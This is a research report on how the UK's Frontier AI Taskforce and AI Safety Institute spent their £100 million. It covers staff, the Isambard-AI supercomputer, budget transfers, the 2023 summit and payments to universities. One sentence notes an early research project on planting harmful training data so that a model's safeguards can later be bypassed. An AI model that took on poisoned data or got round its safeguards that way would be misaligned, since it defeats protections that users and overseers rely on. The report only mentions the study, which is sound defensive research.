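There is no known count of the Taskforce's civil servants. In December 2023 Munby said that DSIT's dedicated AI teams had around 120 people, out of a little over 2,000 in the department. Two months later Saqib Bhatti, a DSIT minister, said that the AI policy directorate and the Institute together had roughly 200 officials. DSIT may have hired quickly over the winter, or Munby and Bhatti may have counted different teams. Both totals include people who worked on regulation and general AI strategy, whom DSIT would probably have had to pay even without a Taskforce.

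Still, Bhatti's figure can be used to estimate a rough upper limit on staff costs. Without the 23 researchers, it leaves about 177 officials. If each earned £60,000, which is a guess, they would have cost about £83,000 apiece with pension and national insurance, or £14.7 million a year. Adding the inflated £6 million for researchers gives about £21 million. Staff costs would have reached even that total only if DSIT had charged the Taskforce's budget for a full year of every AI official it had in February 2024.

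## What compute announcements show about who paid for the computers

Since the Taskforce seems to have spent little on people and outside evaluators, computers are the obvious place to look for the rest of the £100 million. Research on large AI models needs a lot of processing power, or "compute", which comes from expensive chips called GPUs. The biggest machine linked to the Taskforce is Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer at the University of Bristol. But the money for it probably came from a separate fund, and it didn't fully open until July 2025, 20 months after the Taskforce ended.

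### What the Taskforce used in 2023

In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce said it was getting computing infrastructure with the help of No10 Data Science, the Prime Minister's data science team. Its researchers wanted it for fine-tuning (training an existing model further) and interpretability research (studying how a model works internally). The Taskforce didn't say what the computers were, who owned them or what they cost.

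A search for cloud computing contracts in the Taskforce's name found none, but this is only weak evidence that it paid for no cloud time. The researchers may have used an existing No10 Data Science account or a DSIT contract that covered the whole department. Neither arrangement would have needed a new contract notice.

The Taskforce's computing bill for 2023 was probably small. Renting 100 advanced chips at £10 an hour each, a deliberately high guess, and running them day and night for the 137 days between Hogarth's appointment and the end of the Taskforce would have cost £3.3 million. A team that started with one researcher is unlikely to have used that much. The Institute could have spent considerably more. At the same price, 100 chips would have cost it £8.8 million a year, and it had to wait until mid-2025 for the full Bristol machine. Cloud time may therefore be one of the larger missing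 costs in the period to March 2025.

The Taskforce also needed access to the AI companies' models. Several companies promised this in June 2023, and the Taskforce was still working out the arrangements with them in late October. Neither of its first two progress reports mentions a fee. The companies may have given special access for free, since they had publicly promised it to the Prime Minister. But they normally charge for ordinary use of their models, and testing can involve a very large number of queries, so the Taskforce may have paid for some of them.

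### Two separate sums of £100 million

The Taskforce was also to get computing power from the AI Research Resource, a national set of supercomputers for AI research. The two budgets are easy to confuse because both began at £100 million. UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* records that ministers announced the money for the AI Research Resource in the March 2023 Budget. They announced the money for the Taskforce in April.

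In April the UK government said the Taskforce's money came "on top of" the £900 million for supercomputers. That £900 million was for the AI Research Resource and an "exascale" supercomputer, a much larger machine for general scientific use. In September the government's *Bristol set to host UK’s most powerful supercomputer to turbocharge AI innovation* linked Isambard-AI to the £900 million.

On 1 November, the day before the Taskforce became the Institute, ministers tripled funding for the AI Research Resource to £300 million. According to the UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*, £225 million of this was for Isambard-AI. The package also included Dawn, a smaller machine at the University of Cambridge.

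### Whether Taskforce money went into Isambard-AI

The Taskforce said only that it had "supported" DSIT and the university in setting up Isambard-AI, which could mean that it gave money, advice or political backing. Advice seems the most likely, because ministers had said in April that the Taskforce would help ensure that the compute money from the Budget, which was separate from its own funding, was well invested.

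The documents behind the award also suggest that the money came from a separate fund. The University of Bristol's *Isambard AI* (2023), a procurement notice, says DSIT was funding the machine through UKRI. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Schedule 1*, an extract from the grant conditions, lists the Taskforce among the public bodies the machine would serve but doesn't mention it as a funder.

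The main gap in this evidence is that neither the government nor UKRI said where ministers got the extra £200 million they announced on 1 November. In principle, ministers could have taken part of it from the Taskforce. The grant's project description, the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Schedule 4*, says the Treasury provided the funding under an agreement with UKRI dated 23 October 2023. But the Taskforce's budget also came from the Treasury, so this doesn't rule out a transfer from the Taskforce.

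Mian's answer to MPs on 8 November, that the Institute had the whole £100 million, is more useful. It would have been badly wrong if a large part of the money had gone to Bristol the week before. A small contribution is still possible, but no known record shows one.

### What Bristol received

The award process moved quickly. *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity* (Williams and Alam, 2024), a set of slides by two members of the Bristol team, dates the government's feedback on the university's proposal to August 2023. On 13 September, the day ministers named Bristol as the host, the university gave suppliers on an existing framework two weeks to bid. The only bid came from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which was already supplying another Bristol supercomputer, and the university finished assessing it on 2 October.

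The contract was worth £175,875,000 before VAT, or 78% of the £225 million. If the university had to pay 20% VAT and couldn't reclaim it, the contract cost £211 million, leaving £14 million for everything else.

Later figures suggest that £225 million was not the full cost. *Status of UK AI Supercomputing* (Alam, 2025) put the cost of building Isambard-AI at more than £200 million and total investment at more than £300 million over five years. The difference is presumably mostly running costs. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* gives a figure of about £350 million by 2030, but this covers both Isambard-AI and Dawn.

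| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| £100 million | AI Research Resource, as announced in March 2023 |
| £300 million | AI Research Resource, as announced in November 2023 |
| £225 million | Isambard-AI's part of the £300 million |
| £175.9 million | Hewlett Packard Enterprise contract, before VAT |
| More than £200 million | Building Isambard-AI, including its data centre and cooling |
| More than £300 million | Isambard-AI over five years |
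| About £350 million | Isambard-AI and Dawn by 2030 |

Bristol's UKRI grant was in effect a capital award that also covered several years of running costs. It runs from October 2023 to December 2029 and pays for hardware, software, site preparation, electricity, security and operating staff.

Under the grant's conditions, the funded project consists of buying the machine, running it and managing access to it, and "expressly excludes" the research that people carry out on it. The grant therefore pays engineers to keep the machine running but doesn't pay anyone at Bristol to study AI safety, even though the conditions put "AI safety research" first among the machine's purposes. In a list of UKRI grants by university, the award could still appear as a very large grant for AI.

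Bristol did benefit from hosting the supercomputer. The grant covers agreed indirect costs as well as direct ones, and it helped the university build a specialist team. According to *The Isambard supercomputers* (Williams, 2025), the university also gets 5% of the machine's time, equivalent to about 270 chips running continuously. Its academics could use that time for safety research, but they would need other funding for salaries.

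### When the computers were ready

Ministers said in November 2023 that the machines would be running from summer 2024. The grant schedule allowed slightly more time, with the first 168 chips due by the end of March 2024, the full system by the end of September and the start of the research phase in December.

Isambard-AI's first 168 chips arrived on time, but the rest came online much later. In an April 2026 parliamentary answer, Kanishka Narayan, a DSIT minister, said that Isambard-AI was still under construction in July 2024 and that the AI Research Resource became operational in July 2025. By then Isambard-AI had about 5,448 chips. Ministers had expected Dawn to be running by the end of 2023, but in July 2024 it offered only a limited service to early users, using around 400 of its 1,024 chips.

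The Taskforce itself therefore never got to use Isambard-AI. On 30 October 2023 Hogarth wrote that the investment in compute had fundamentally changed what researchers inside the Taskforce could do. The first chips were more than four months away when he wrote this, and the Taskforce ended three days later.

### Who could use Isambard-AI

The grant conditions allowed universities, non-profit research organisations and public bodies to use the machine, but prohibited commercial use. Users would normally own their results and had to make reasonable efforts to share useful findings with the public.

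In December 2023 Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that DSIT was still working out how people would get access. She said the purpose was to help researchers and that taxpayers would not pay for computing power for companies like Google. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Applying for Access* now lists a route for "high-potential" British start-ups, so officials have either relaxed the ban on commercial use or interpreted it narrowly.

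Outside bodies, mainly DSIT and UKRI, decide who gets most of the machine's time, and Bristol's supercomputing centre can't give the projects they choose extra hours or more time to finish. Permanent academic staff at Bristol can apply for part of the university's own 5%, but these awards are "considerably smaller" than UKRI's entry-level ones.

Academics elsewhere apply for GPU hours, where one GPU hour is the use of one chip for one hour. The entry-level route offers up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months, enough to run fewer than five chips continuously. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* offers between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours, and the largest award would run about 160 chips for a year. UKRI says of both routes that "no funding is provided", so a professor who wins time on the machine still needs another grant to pay a researcher to use it.

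Safety research is not among the priorities listed in the larger call, which include nuclear fusion, medical research and quantum technologies. It was also missing from the priorities in the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity*, a June 2025 call for researchers in universities and public bodies, though a safety project might have qualified under "fundamental AI research" or national security, which were both listed.

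Some academics probably did use Isambard-AI to study safety. Alam's examples of early projects include one on how easily an attacker could plant harmful training data that would later let people bypass a model's safeguards. By April 2025 the machine had supported more than 100 projects across all subjects. The number of projects rose to around 1,000, with more than 4,000 users, in its first full year, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*.

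### What priority access meant

The government promised the Taskforce "priority access", and DSIT promised the Institute the same, but neither specified a number of hours or a share of the machines. The promise could have meant that the Institute's work would go to the front of the queue, or that DSIT would set aside part of the capacity for it.

The second reading looks more likely. The April 2024 slides by Williams and Alam list the Institute separately from the general allocation schemes, next to the shares for the university and the National Composites Centre, where the machine stands. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (July 2025) promised "dedicated" access for the Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit, another government team. No figure for the Institute's share appears to have been published.

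Any reserved share reduces the computing time academics can apply for. If the Institute had 10%, for example, it would have about 545 chips, twice Bristol's share. But the government expected the two new machines to increase public computing power for AI at least 30-fold, so academics would still have far more than before, though they would not get all of the increase.

Priority access let the Institute get computing power that it might not have to pay for from the £100 million. DSIT could have charged the Institute for its share, but no known record shows that it did.

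## What accounts and information requests show about the whole £100 million

Searches found no figure for what the Taskforce or the Institute spent in 2023–24 or 2024–25, and no official split of the £100 million between the two years. The best evidence is a set of changes to DSIT's budget. At least £20 million of the Taskforce's money came from other departments, and by February 2024 DSIT had given up £10 million of the Taskforce's 2023–24 budget. DSIT also spent £27.7 million on the November 2023 summit, which may have come from the same £100 million.

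### What DSIT discloses

The spending summary in DSIT's *Annual report and accounts 2023–24* (2024) divides the core department's spending into a few broad lines. The Taskforce's budget fell under "Support for the Digital, Broadcasting and Media sectors", a £226.7 million line that also included work on cyber security and emergency alerts. If the Taskforce and the Institute had spent £50 million that year, it would have been less than a quarter of the line, and an outsider could not have identified it.

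DSIT underspent its budget by £53.0 million on resource (day-to-day) costs and by £244.5 million on capital, which includes most research. The causes it named do not include the Taskforce, and they explain all but £9.6 million of the resource underspend and £8.4 million of the capital underspend. A Taskforce underspend of up to £18 million could fit within the unexplained amount, and a larger one is possible if overspending on other programmes offset part of it. DSIT measured these underspends against its revised budget, so they exclude any money it had already given up by February 2024.

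The monthly payment lists have more detail. DSIT (2024) says it publishes all its spending over £25,000, although it did not post the December 2023 file until 5 August 2024. The lists are useful for checking whether a known supplier was paid, but less useful for finding a total. They omit small payments and normally salaries, and a payment to a cloud computing company may not identify the team that used the service.

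Ministers' answers to Parliament haven't accounted for the whole £100 million. Camrose called it "start-up funding" in September 2023 but didn't break it down by year. That winter the former health secretary Matt Hancock asked how much the government planned to spend in 2024–25 on each of five technologies, including AI. PublicTechnology's *Government has spent £2.5bn on AI in past decade* (2023) reports that the DSIT minister Andrew Griffith replied with a figure for AI spending since 2014.

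DSIT can work out the cost of a single activity when someone asks. It answered a freedom of information request about the summit in 18 days, so it could probably produce a cost figure for the Taskforce too.

### Money from other departments

Departments can revise their budgets late in the financial year through Supplementary Estimates. HM Treasury's *Central Government Supply Estimates 2023-24* (2024), published that February, lists seven transfers to DSIT for the "Foundation Model Taskforce", a name the government had dropped more than five months earlier.

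| Source of the transfer | £ million | Type of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Department for Work and Pensions | 6.00 | Capital |
| HM Revenue and Customs | 4.00 | Capital |
| Security and intelligence agencies | 3.75 | Capital |
| Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs | 2.00 | Capital |
| Department for Transport | 2.00 | Resource |
| Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office | 2.00 | Resource |
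| Department for Culture, Media and Sport | 0.50 | Resource |
| Total | 20.25 | |

At least a fifth of the £100 million came from other departments' budgets, so it was not new money for the government as a whole.

The two largest contributors run the benefits and tax systems. They may have paid in because they expected to benefit, since ministers had originally presented the Taskforce partly as a way to bring AI into public services. Or the Treasury may simply have asked departments that could spare the money. The Estimates give no reason for the amounts.

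The contributions continued in 2024–25. In a memorandum to Parliament about that year's budget, DSIT (2024) reported a £6.5 million increase in capital contributions from several departments, which it now described as contributions to the Institute. If that increase came on top of the previous year's £15.75 million in capital, the departments gave £22.25 million in 2024–25 and, including the 2023–24 transfers, £42.5 million over the two years.

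The rest presumably came from DSIT's own budget or directly from the Treasury. In 2023–24 DSIT moved £37.9 million of capital into the Taskforce's broad budget line from other parts of the department. The Estimates don't give the purpose of this transfer. It could include DSIT's share of the £100 million, but it could just as easily have been for something else.

### How much belonged to each year

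The clearest evidence of how DSIT divided the money between the two years is the £10 million of capital it gave up in the first year. It did this through budget exchange, which let it ask for the same amount back later.

DSIT must therefore have expected, by early 2024, that the Institute could not spend all its research money before the end of March. This fits the slow start to hiring and the small contracts. The £10 million is about two and a half times the value of all the known contracts with outside evaluators. It is unclear whether the Treasury added the money back in 2024–25, though that was the purpose of the arrangement.

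There is no evidence that the original split between the two years was even. If it was, the exchange would have changed it from £50 million in each year to £40 million and £60 million. But a new team would normally need less in its first year, so ministers may have planned for something like £30 million and £70 million from the start.

The budget documents for 2024–25 include two more changes, but they don't show the Institute's total budget. DSIT moved £4.9 million of the Institute's money from administration to capital because it had put the costs in the wrong category (DSIT, 2025). The Institute's original administration budget must therefore have been at least £4.9 million. DSIT also moved £16.2 million into administration under an agreement covering both the Institute and the National Cyber Security Programme. It didn't say how much of this was for the Institute, and elsewhere in the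 same memorandum it linked the whole sum to the cyber programme.

DSIT could also have used some of the £100 million for something else. Under the rules in HM Treasury's *Central Government Supply Estimates 2024-25* (2024), a department can move money between its budget lines without going back to Parliament, unless the amount is large compared with its whole budget or the new use is novel or contentious. It can't move money between capital and resource this way. The full £100 million was less than 1% of DSIT's budget for 2023–24 alone, so the size limit would probably not have prevented such a move.

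The Treasury can "ring-fence" a budget, which prevents a department from using any savings in it elsewhere without permission. For 2024–25, DSIT listed depreciation and financial transactions, such as loans and investments, as ring-fenced. It did not list the Institute, but it was still discussing further ring fences with the Treasury.

### Who paid for the summit

According to DSIT's reply to the freedom of information request, *Cost of the AI Safety Summit* (2024), the summit cost the department £27.7 million in 2023–24, about seven times the value of the known evaluator contracts. DSIT gave no breakdown and did not say which budget the money came from.

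If the Taskforce's budget covered the full cost of the summit, £72.3 million was left for everything else until March 2025, and the known evaluator contracts would be 5.4% of that remainder instead of 3.9% of the full £100 million. If DSIT paid for the summit from another budget, the whole £100 million was still available.

DSIT probably paid for most of the summit separately. Six days after the summit, Mian said the Institute had £100 million. If the summit had used £27.7 million of that, his figure would have been wrong by more than a quarter. HM Treasury also listed the summit and the Taskforce separately. DSIT sent the culture department £562,000 for the "AI Summit" in the same year that the culture department sent DSIT £500,000 for the Taskforce.

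A summit's costs are mostly day-to-day, such as security, catering and travel, but more than three-quarters of the money that other departments gave the Taskforce in 2023–24 was capital. DSIT got approval that year to turn £32.6 million of capital into resource, the budget for day-to-day spending. That would have been enough for the summit, but none of it came directly from the budget line that included the Taskforce.

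On the other hand, DSIT had to pay for the summit somehow. The government had sent the department's original budget to Parliament in May 2023, before Sunak announced the summit. Departments with unexpected costs can ask for extra money from a central fund called the Reserve, but none of DSIT's claims that year mentions the summit. The largest was £42.1 million for administration, of which DSIT later attributed £26.9 million to a programme called Matrix and £15.2 million to other administrative costs. Even if the entire £15.2 million went on the summit, DSIT still had to find another £12.5 million, and the Taskforce's budget was an obvious possible source.

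The two budgets may also overlap slightly, because DSIT may have counted Faculty's summit-linked contract in the £27.7 million.

### Adding up the known and estimated costs

The table compares the £100 million with the separate figures for contracts, staff and computers, extended to March 2025. The low figures include only the known contracts and a modest research payroll. The high figures are deliberately generous.

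The grants row covers the Institute's first grant scheme. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* put the scheme at £8.5 million, with £4 million for the first phase. All figures in the table are rounded to the nearest million.

| £ million, April 2023 to March 2025 | Low | High | What the high figure assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced total | 100 | 100 | |
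| Outside evaluators | 4 | 16 | The Institute kept buying at its early 2024 rate for another year |
| Researchers | 5 | 10 | 60 researchers by the end of 2024, all on maximum pay |
| Other officials | 0 | 29 | The £100 million paid for every other AI official in DSIT for two years |
| Computing | 0 | 16 | 100 rented chips ran day and night from June 2023 |
| Grants | 0 | 9 | The Institute paid out the whole scheme by March 2025 |
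| Subtotal | 9 | 80 | |
| Unexplained, if DSIT paid for the summit separately | 91 | 20 | |
| Summit | 28 | 28 | |
| Unexplained, if the summit came out of the £100 million | 63 | None (8 over) | |

These ranges are very wide, mainly because little is known about 2024–25. The known contracts ended in May 2024, so most of the high figure for outside evaluators is an extrapolation.

The high column is also unlikely to be right as a whole. Its largest item is £29 million for other officials, most of whom DSIT would probably have employed anyway. Without them, the high subtotal falls to £51 million. That leaves £49 million unexplained if DSIT paid for the summit separately, or £21 million if it didn't. The real gap is therefore probably in the tens of millions, though DSIT may simply never have spent that money.

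### What could fill the gap

Underspending is the explanation with the best evidence, because DSIT expected £10 million to go unused in 2023–24. But if the Institute got that money back and spent it the following year, it doesn't explain any of the two-year gap. DSIT also gave up £5.4 million of unused capital from the same broad budget line in 2023–24. Some of this could have been the Taskforce's, but HM Treasury did not name a programme. There is less evidence of underspending in 2024–25. The increase in other departments' contributions suggests that DSIT expected the Institute to spend more that year, but a growing team can still spend less than an ambitious budget allows.

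Some of the rest could have gone to work on public services, which stayed with DSIT when the Institute took over the safety work. The count of safety contracts would not include contracts for AI tools in hospitals or schools. However, DSIT described the other departments' money as contributions to the Institute, which suggests that most of the funding moved there with the safety work. The Cabinet Office and No10 also led the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, so DSIT had less reason to pay for public service projects itself.

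Secret security work is harder to rule out. The intelligence agencies put £3.75 million into the Taskforce, so they were evidently interested in what it did, and DSIT might not have published a contract for classified tests.

In 2023–24 DSIT made a much larger transfer in the other direction, giving the agencies £33.2 million for "R&D Compute". This was probably not Taskforce money, although it equals about a third of the £100 million. DSIT took it from the science and research line, while HM Treasury put the Taskforce's transfers in the digital and media line and labelled each one with the Taskforce's name.

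DSIT could also have used some of the Institute's money for Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer, but it is unlikely to have needed to. It listed support for the AI Research Resource at Bristol among the 2024–25 costs that it had "absorbed within existing budget limits", and those limits included a capital budget of £13.8 billion. Later that year DSIT returned £539 million to the Treasury, partly because the AI Research Resource needed less than expected.

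## What appointments and award records show about universities

Universities could have received some of the money that the accounts leave unexplained. The Taskforce took on academics from Oxford and Cambridge, but a search of DSIT's payment records for part of the period found no Taskforce payment to a university. With a generous allowance for payments the search could have missed, universities probably received between nothing and £2.6 million from the Taskforce and the early Institute by the end of March 2024.

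### Who the academics were and who paid them

A university receives money for an academic's appointment mainly when the academic is seconded. Advisers may work for free or for a fee, which usually goes to them personally.

| Academic | Role | University post | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarin Gal | Research director from September 2023 | Kept his post at Oxford | Undisclosed |
| David Krueger | Helped plan the research for about six months | Returned to academia in early 2024 | Undisclosed |
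| Yoshua Bengio | Member of the advisory board | Kept his post at Montréal | Undisclosed |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | DSIT's first frontier AI researcher, from April 2023 | Paused his PhD | Presumably DSIT |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director from February 2024 | Oxford professor; unclear whether he kept the post | Undisclosed |

No known source calls any of the five a secondee.

Gal held two jobs. Christ Church, Oxford's *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce* (2023) describes him as the college's tutorial fellow in computer science and doesn't mention any leave. The University of Oxford's *Yarin Gal* lists him as an associate professor and head of a machine learning research group, while the AI Security Institute's *Yarin Gal* lists him as a research director. If DSIT paid him directly for part of the week, Oxford may have saved some of his salary.

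Krueger's role is less clear. In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce said only that he would be "working with the Taskforce" as it planned its research before the summit. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* called the role consultative. But on 1 November, in an interview published by the University of Cambridge (2023), Krueger described himself as "a research director in the Frontier AI Taskforce". *David Krueger*, a profile by the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, also gives him that title.

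If Krueger was a consultant, he would probably have invoiced DSIT himself, whereas Cambridge might have reclaimed his salary if he was a research director on secondment. In February 2024 Hogarth thanked Krueger for six months' help and said he was "returning to his work in academia". This suggests Krueger had spent much of his time at the Taskforce, but he could have done so as a consultant.

As an adviser, Bengio sat on the board and reviewed a discussion paper for the summit, along with other academics and people from industry. The UK government's *Frontier AI* says these reviewers "only provided comments for consideration". He later chaired an international scientific report on AI safety, for which the Institute provided the secretariat. Any payment to his university would have gone to Canada, so it wouldn't count towards what British universities received.

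Rajkumar is the only one of the five whom the Taskforce described as a DSIT employee. His salary may not have come from the £100 million, since he joined the month ministers announced it, two months before the Taskforce had a chair. Summerfield joined three months after the Taskforce became the Institute, so any payment to Oxford for his time came from the Institute.

### What a research group gains and loses

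An appointment can give a research group access to AI models that it couldn't easily get with a grant. AI companies had promised to let the Taskforce's researchers study their models in unusual depth, and by February 2024 the Institute was testing some models before release. Appointed academics also had some influence over what the government studied. Krueger helped plan the first research programme, and Summerfield was to lead the work on AI's effects on society.

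Students can benefit too. *Xander Davies*, a profile from the AI safety research training programme MATS, describes one of Gal's doctoral students at Oxford, who also leads the Institute's red-teaming group. He gets to work on the safeguards of the most advanced models, although this leaves him less time for other research at Oxford.

The appointment itself doesn't pay for the doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who do much of a group's work. It also doesn't let the academic choose the questions freely. In his Cambridge interview, Krueger said preventing unintended behaviour required a better understanding of how AI systems learn and generalise from limited data. Three months later, the Institute's testing plans were mostly about what existing models could do and how well their safeguards worked. Hogarth promised more basic safety research "in the coming months", so the difference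 may have been one of timing.

*David Krueger*, a private funder's grant record, shows a $200,000 award in February 2021 for computing for Krueger's group at Cambridge, which had fewer than two GPUs per member at the time. The funder argued that a professor running a safety lab could train a steady supply of new researchers. The grant paid for computing his students could use, which paying Krueger to work in Whitehall would not have provided.

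Universities have to cover for professors who are away at the Taskforce. Krueger's six months there probably included the whole autumn term. Colleagues can take over lectures fairly easily, but they will find it harder to supervise a doctoral student whose project depends on the absent professor's expertise. The professor's research group may also apply for fewer grants.

Reimbursement only partly makes up for this. Suppose a professor costs £150,000 a year, including pension and employer's tax, and spends half the week at DSIT. The university would get £75,000 a year, which might pay for a postdoc, but if it spent the money on replacement teaching, the research group would gain nothing. If DSIT employed the professor directly for half the week, the university would save roughly the same amount and face the same choice.

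### What the payment records contain

DSIT's monthly lists of payments over £25,000 are the most direct way to check whether money reached universities. The search covered every line of the lists for September 2023, during the Taskforce's lifetime, and March 2024, the last month of the financial year. It was done by university name because DSIT's spending categories are unreliable. For example, DSIT filed grants to the universities of York and Surrey under "companies".

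In September DSIT paid about £884,000 to four universities: York, Surrey, King's College London and Teesside. Almost all of it was for research on telecoms networks. Teesside's £69,533 came from a "Tactical Fund", but the list gives no purpose for it. None of the entries mentions AI or the Taskforce.

The September list is weak evidence about the Taskforce because it has no heading for the Taskforce and shows no payment to Trail of Bits, which had finished its first contract on 21 August. DSIT presumably paid for that contract in another month, and it could have paid a university in another month too.

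The March list is more useful because DSIT gave the Institute its own heading. The 15 payments under that heading total £1.6 million, and none went to a named university.

| Supplier | Payments in March 2024 | Total (£) |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 2 | 680,251 |
| Prolific Academic | 2 | 207,547 |
| Gryphon Scientific | 2 | 184,483 |
| Name withheld | 2 | 140,685 |
| Alan Turing Institute | 2 | 117,027 |
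| Crystal Peak Security | 1 | 116,666 |
| Fuzzy Labs | 3 | 103,500 |
| Signature Science | 1 | 51,871 |
| Total | 15 | 1,602,030 |

Despite its name, Prolific Academic is a company that recruits people for online studies. The Alan Turing Institute is closer to a university, and Gal's Oxford profile lists him as a research fellow at the institute. DSIT recorded its two payments to the Turing as consultancy. It also labelled the Turing a "grant" supplier, but it gave the same label to AtkinsRéalis, an engineering firm, so the label isn't good evidence of a grant.

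It is unclear whether the £117,027 in payments was part of the £160,750 red-teaming contract with the Turing's trading company, since the amounts don't match in any obvious way.

The main uncertainty about March is who received the two payments with withheld names. DSIT filed both as research and development. A university could have received them, but departments rarely have a reason to withhold a university's name unless the work is sensitive. Even if both went to universities, that would be 9% of the Institute's listed payments that month.

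The search did find universities that DSIT paid through other programmes. In the same March list, at least eight received a total of more than £1.9 million. In February, DSIT paid Surrey £1.68 million from a telecoms fund in a single transaction, more than the total of the Institute's listed payments in March. DSIT was giving large grants directly to universities during this period, but as far as the lists show, none were for AI safety.

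### Two contracts that probably didn't go to universities

None of the thirteen known contracts for AI safety research went to a university, but contract notices miss some of the spending. Prolific, Crystal Peak, Fuzzy Labs and Signature Science held none of those contracts, yet they received £479,584 of the March payments, about 30% of the total.

The payments do help with the two contracts that Stotles lists without a supplier, either of which a university might have won.

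The "human uplift study" was worth £220,000. DSIT made two payments to Prolific, of £62,264.15 and £145,283.02. If the smaller payment was a service fee before 20% VAT, and the larger was money for participants with no VAT due, the total bill was exactly £220,000. Prolific was therefore very likely the supplier.

Fuzzy Labs is a weaker match for the £289,800 contract for biology tests. DSIT paid it £34,500 three times in March. Seven such payments plus VAT would total exactly £289,800, but there is no evidence of the other four, so this could be a coincidence. Hogarth did name Fuzzy Labs in February as one of the organisations helping to build the Institute's evaluations.

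He also said the Institute now had more than 20 partners, nearly twice as many as in October. The three new ones he named were Fuzzy Labs, Pattern Labs and FutureHouse. None is a university, though those he didn't name could include one.

### What the search could have missed

The biggest gap is that the search did not cover the full payment lists for October to February, when DSIT probably paid most of the Taskforce's outside bills. It also did not cover August, the first month for which DSIT (2024) published a list. DSIT says that its payments for earlier months appeared in the lists of one of its predecessors, the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, but the search did not cover those lists either.

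The search also did not cover UKRI's project database or the government's grants data. The grants data matters more because awards DSIT made directly should appear there. UKRI's database would help only if DSIT had given UKRI some of the Taskforce's money to distribute.

Payments for a secondment could easily fall below the £25,000 threshold. If a university charged DSIT £12,500 a month for a full-time professor, none of the payments would appear, whereas a quarterly bill of £37,500 would.

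DSIT's lists of smaller card purchases cover the whole department. DSIT paid the University of Edinburgh £750 in November 2023 and City University £595 in January 2024. The December list includes no universities. The purposes are unknown, but the amounts look more like course or conference fees than research funding.

### How much universities received

The table covers June 2023 to March 2024 and includes the Taskforce and the early Institute. The high figures are deliberately generous guesses.

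| Route | Known (£ million) | High estimate (£ million) | What the high estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | 0 | 0.5 | Ten unannounced grants of £50,000 each |
| Research contracts | 0 | 1.4 | Universities received the £140,685 with names withheld in March, and the same amount in each of the other nine months |
| Secondments | 0 | 0.6 | DSIT reimbursed universities for Gal, Krueger, Summerfield and five unnamed academics, all full-time |
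| Advice | 0 | 0.1 | Ten academics charged £10,000 each through their universities |
| Total | 0 | 2.6 | |

The secondment figure is based on a cost of £150,000 a year per person. It includes seven months for Gal, six for Krueger and two for Summerfield, or about £190,000 in total. The five unnamed academics, at seven months each, add about £440,000. There is no evidence that they existed, but the Taskforce didn't publish a full list of its researchers.

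Counting the Turing as a university would add about £0.1 million to £0.3 million, depending on whether its March payments were part of the known contract and how much of that contract DSIT had paid by then. The table leaves out Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at Bristol, because its money probably came from a separate fund.

Even the high total is only 2.6% of the £100 million. The true figure could be higher if the Taskforce made a large grant in one of the unchecked months, but a university would probably have announced a grant that size. Universities tend to publicise their research funding, and Gal's college even published a news story about his appointment. No known announcement by a university or the government mentions a research grant from the Taskforce.

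There is good evidence, though not proof, that little of the money reached universities. The March list is good evidence for one month of the Institute's spending, but there is much less evidence for the Taskforce's own lifetime. Checking the remaining payment lists and the government's grants data would probably settle the question for grants and large contracts. Finding out the terms of the academics' appointments would most likely require a freedom of information request, and DSIT could refuse to release an individual's pay.

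## Why so little went to universities as grants

No minister or official appears to have said publicly why universities got no known grants from the Taskforce, so any explanation is partly inferred from how people described its purpose and how DSIT used the money. The best-supported explanation is that the Taskforce wanted a research team inside government and saw outside organisations mainly as suppliers to that team. The November summit also made a grant round in 2023 impractical, but most of the £100 million was probably meant for the period after the summit.

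Universities also won none of the thirteen known contracts for AI safety research, and a reason that explains the lack of grants may not explain this. For example, a grant round takes months, but DSIT could have given a university a contract within weeks.

| Explanation | Does it explain the missing grants? | Does it explain the missing contracts? |
|---|---|---|
| The mission was to build expertise inside government | Mostly | No, because DSIT hired other outsiders |
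| The summit left too little time | For 2023 only | No, because a direct award is quick |
| The work needed confidential access or clearance | Only for sensitive topics | Weakly, because small foreign suppliers won contracts |
| Few university groups did this kind of testing | Weakly, because grants could have created more | Partly |
| UKRI already funded universities | Partly | No, because UKRI doesn't buy tests for DSIT |

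### A research team inside government

If the Taskforce mainly wanted its own experts, it would probably have spent its money on staff and what they needed, and hired academics instead of funding their groups. Its leaders described roughly that plan. On 12 September 2023, in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Hogarth said the Taskforce's core objective was "state capacity", meaning the government's own ability to understand and test AI. Companies had built the most advanced models and were "marking their own homework". TIME's *Ian Hogarth* describes the same aim of letting government do safety research that only industry could do at the time.

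When Baroness Harding asked Hogarth how he would spend the money, he said "primarily on recruiting expert AI researchers into government". He later said the Taskforce was trying to get people to leave academic institutions and AI companies. On 28 November, Camrose, the minister for AI, gave a similar answer about the new Institute, saying its budget went mainly on people, including outside experts, and also on computing and a highly secure workplace (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Neither man mentioned grants. Camrose offered the committee a more detailed breakdown in writing, but searches found no published copy.

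This explanation also fits the money that did go to outsiders. The Taskforce probably spent more on outside evaluators than on its own researchers in 2023, but it could still have been building an in-house programme, because DSIT could use contracts to get tests for its own team.

The £100 million was far more than the team could use. Harding told Hogarth that the sum "does buy you quite a lot" of researchers, and Hogarth said he had ten so far with real frontier expertise. When the committee's chair asked whether all the money was going on salaries, Hogarth replied that he was only describing the spending to date. Even on generous assumptions, research pay would have come to about £10 million by March 2025. A £5 million grant scheme would have used a twentieth of the £100 million, and the Taskforce could probably have funded it without giving up any researchers.

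The AI Security Institute now says it both does in-house research and funds grants, with more than £15 million in grant funding. The mission therefore explains why grants were a low priority for the Taskforce, but it doesn't fully explain why there were none.

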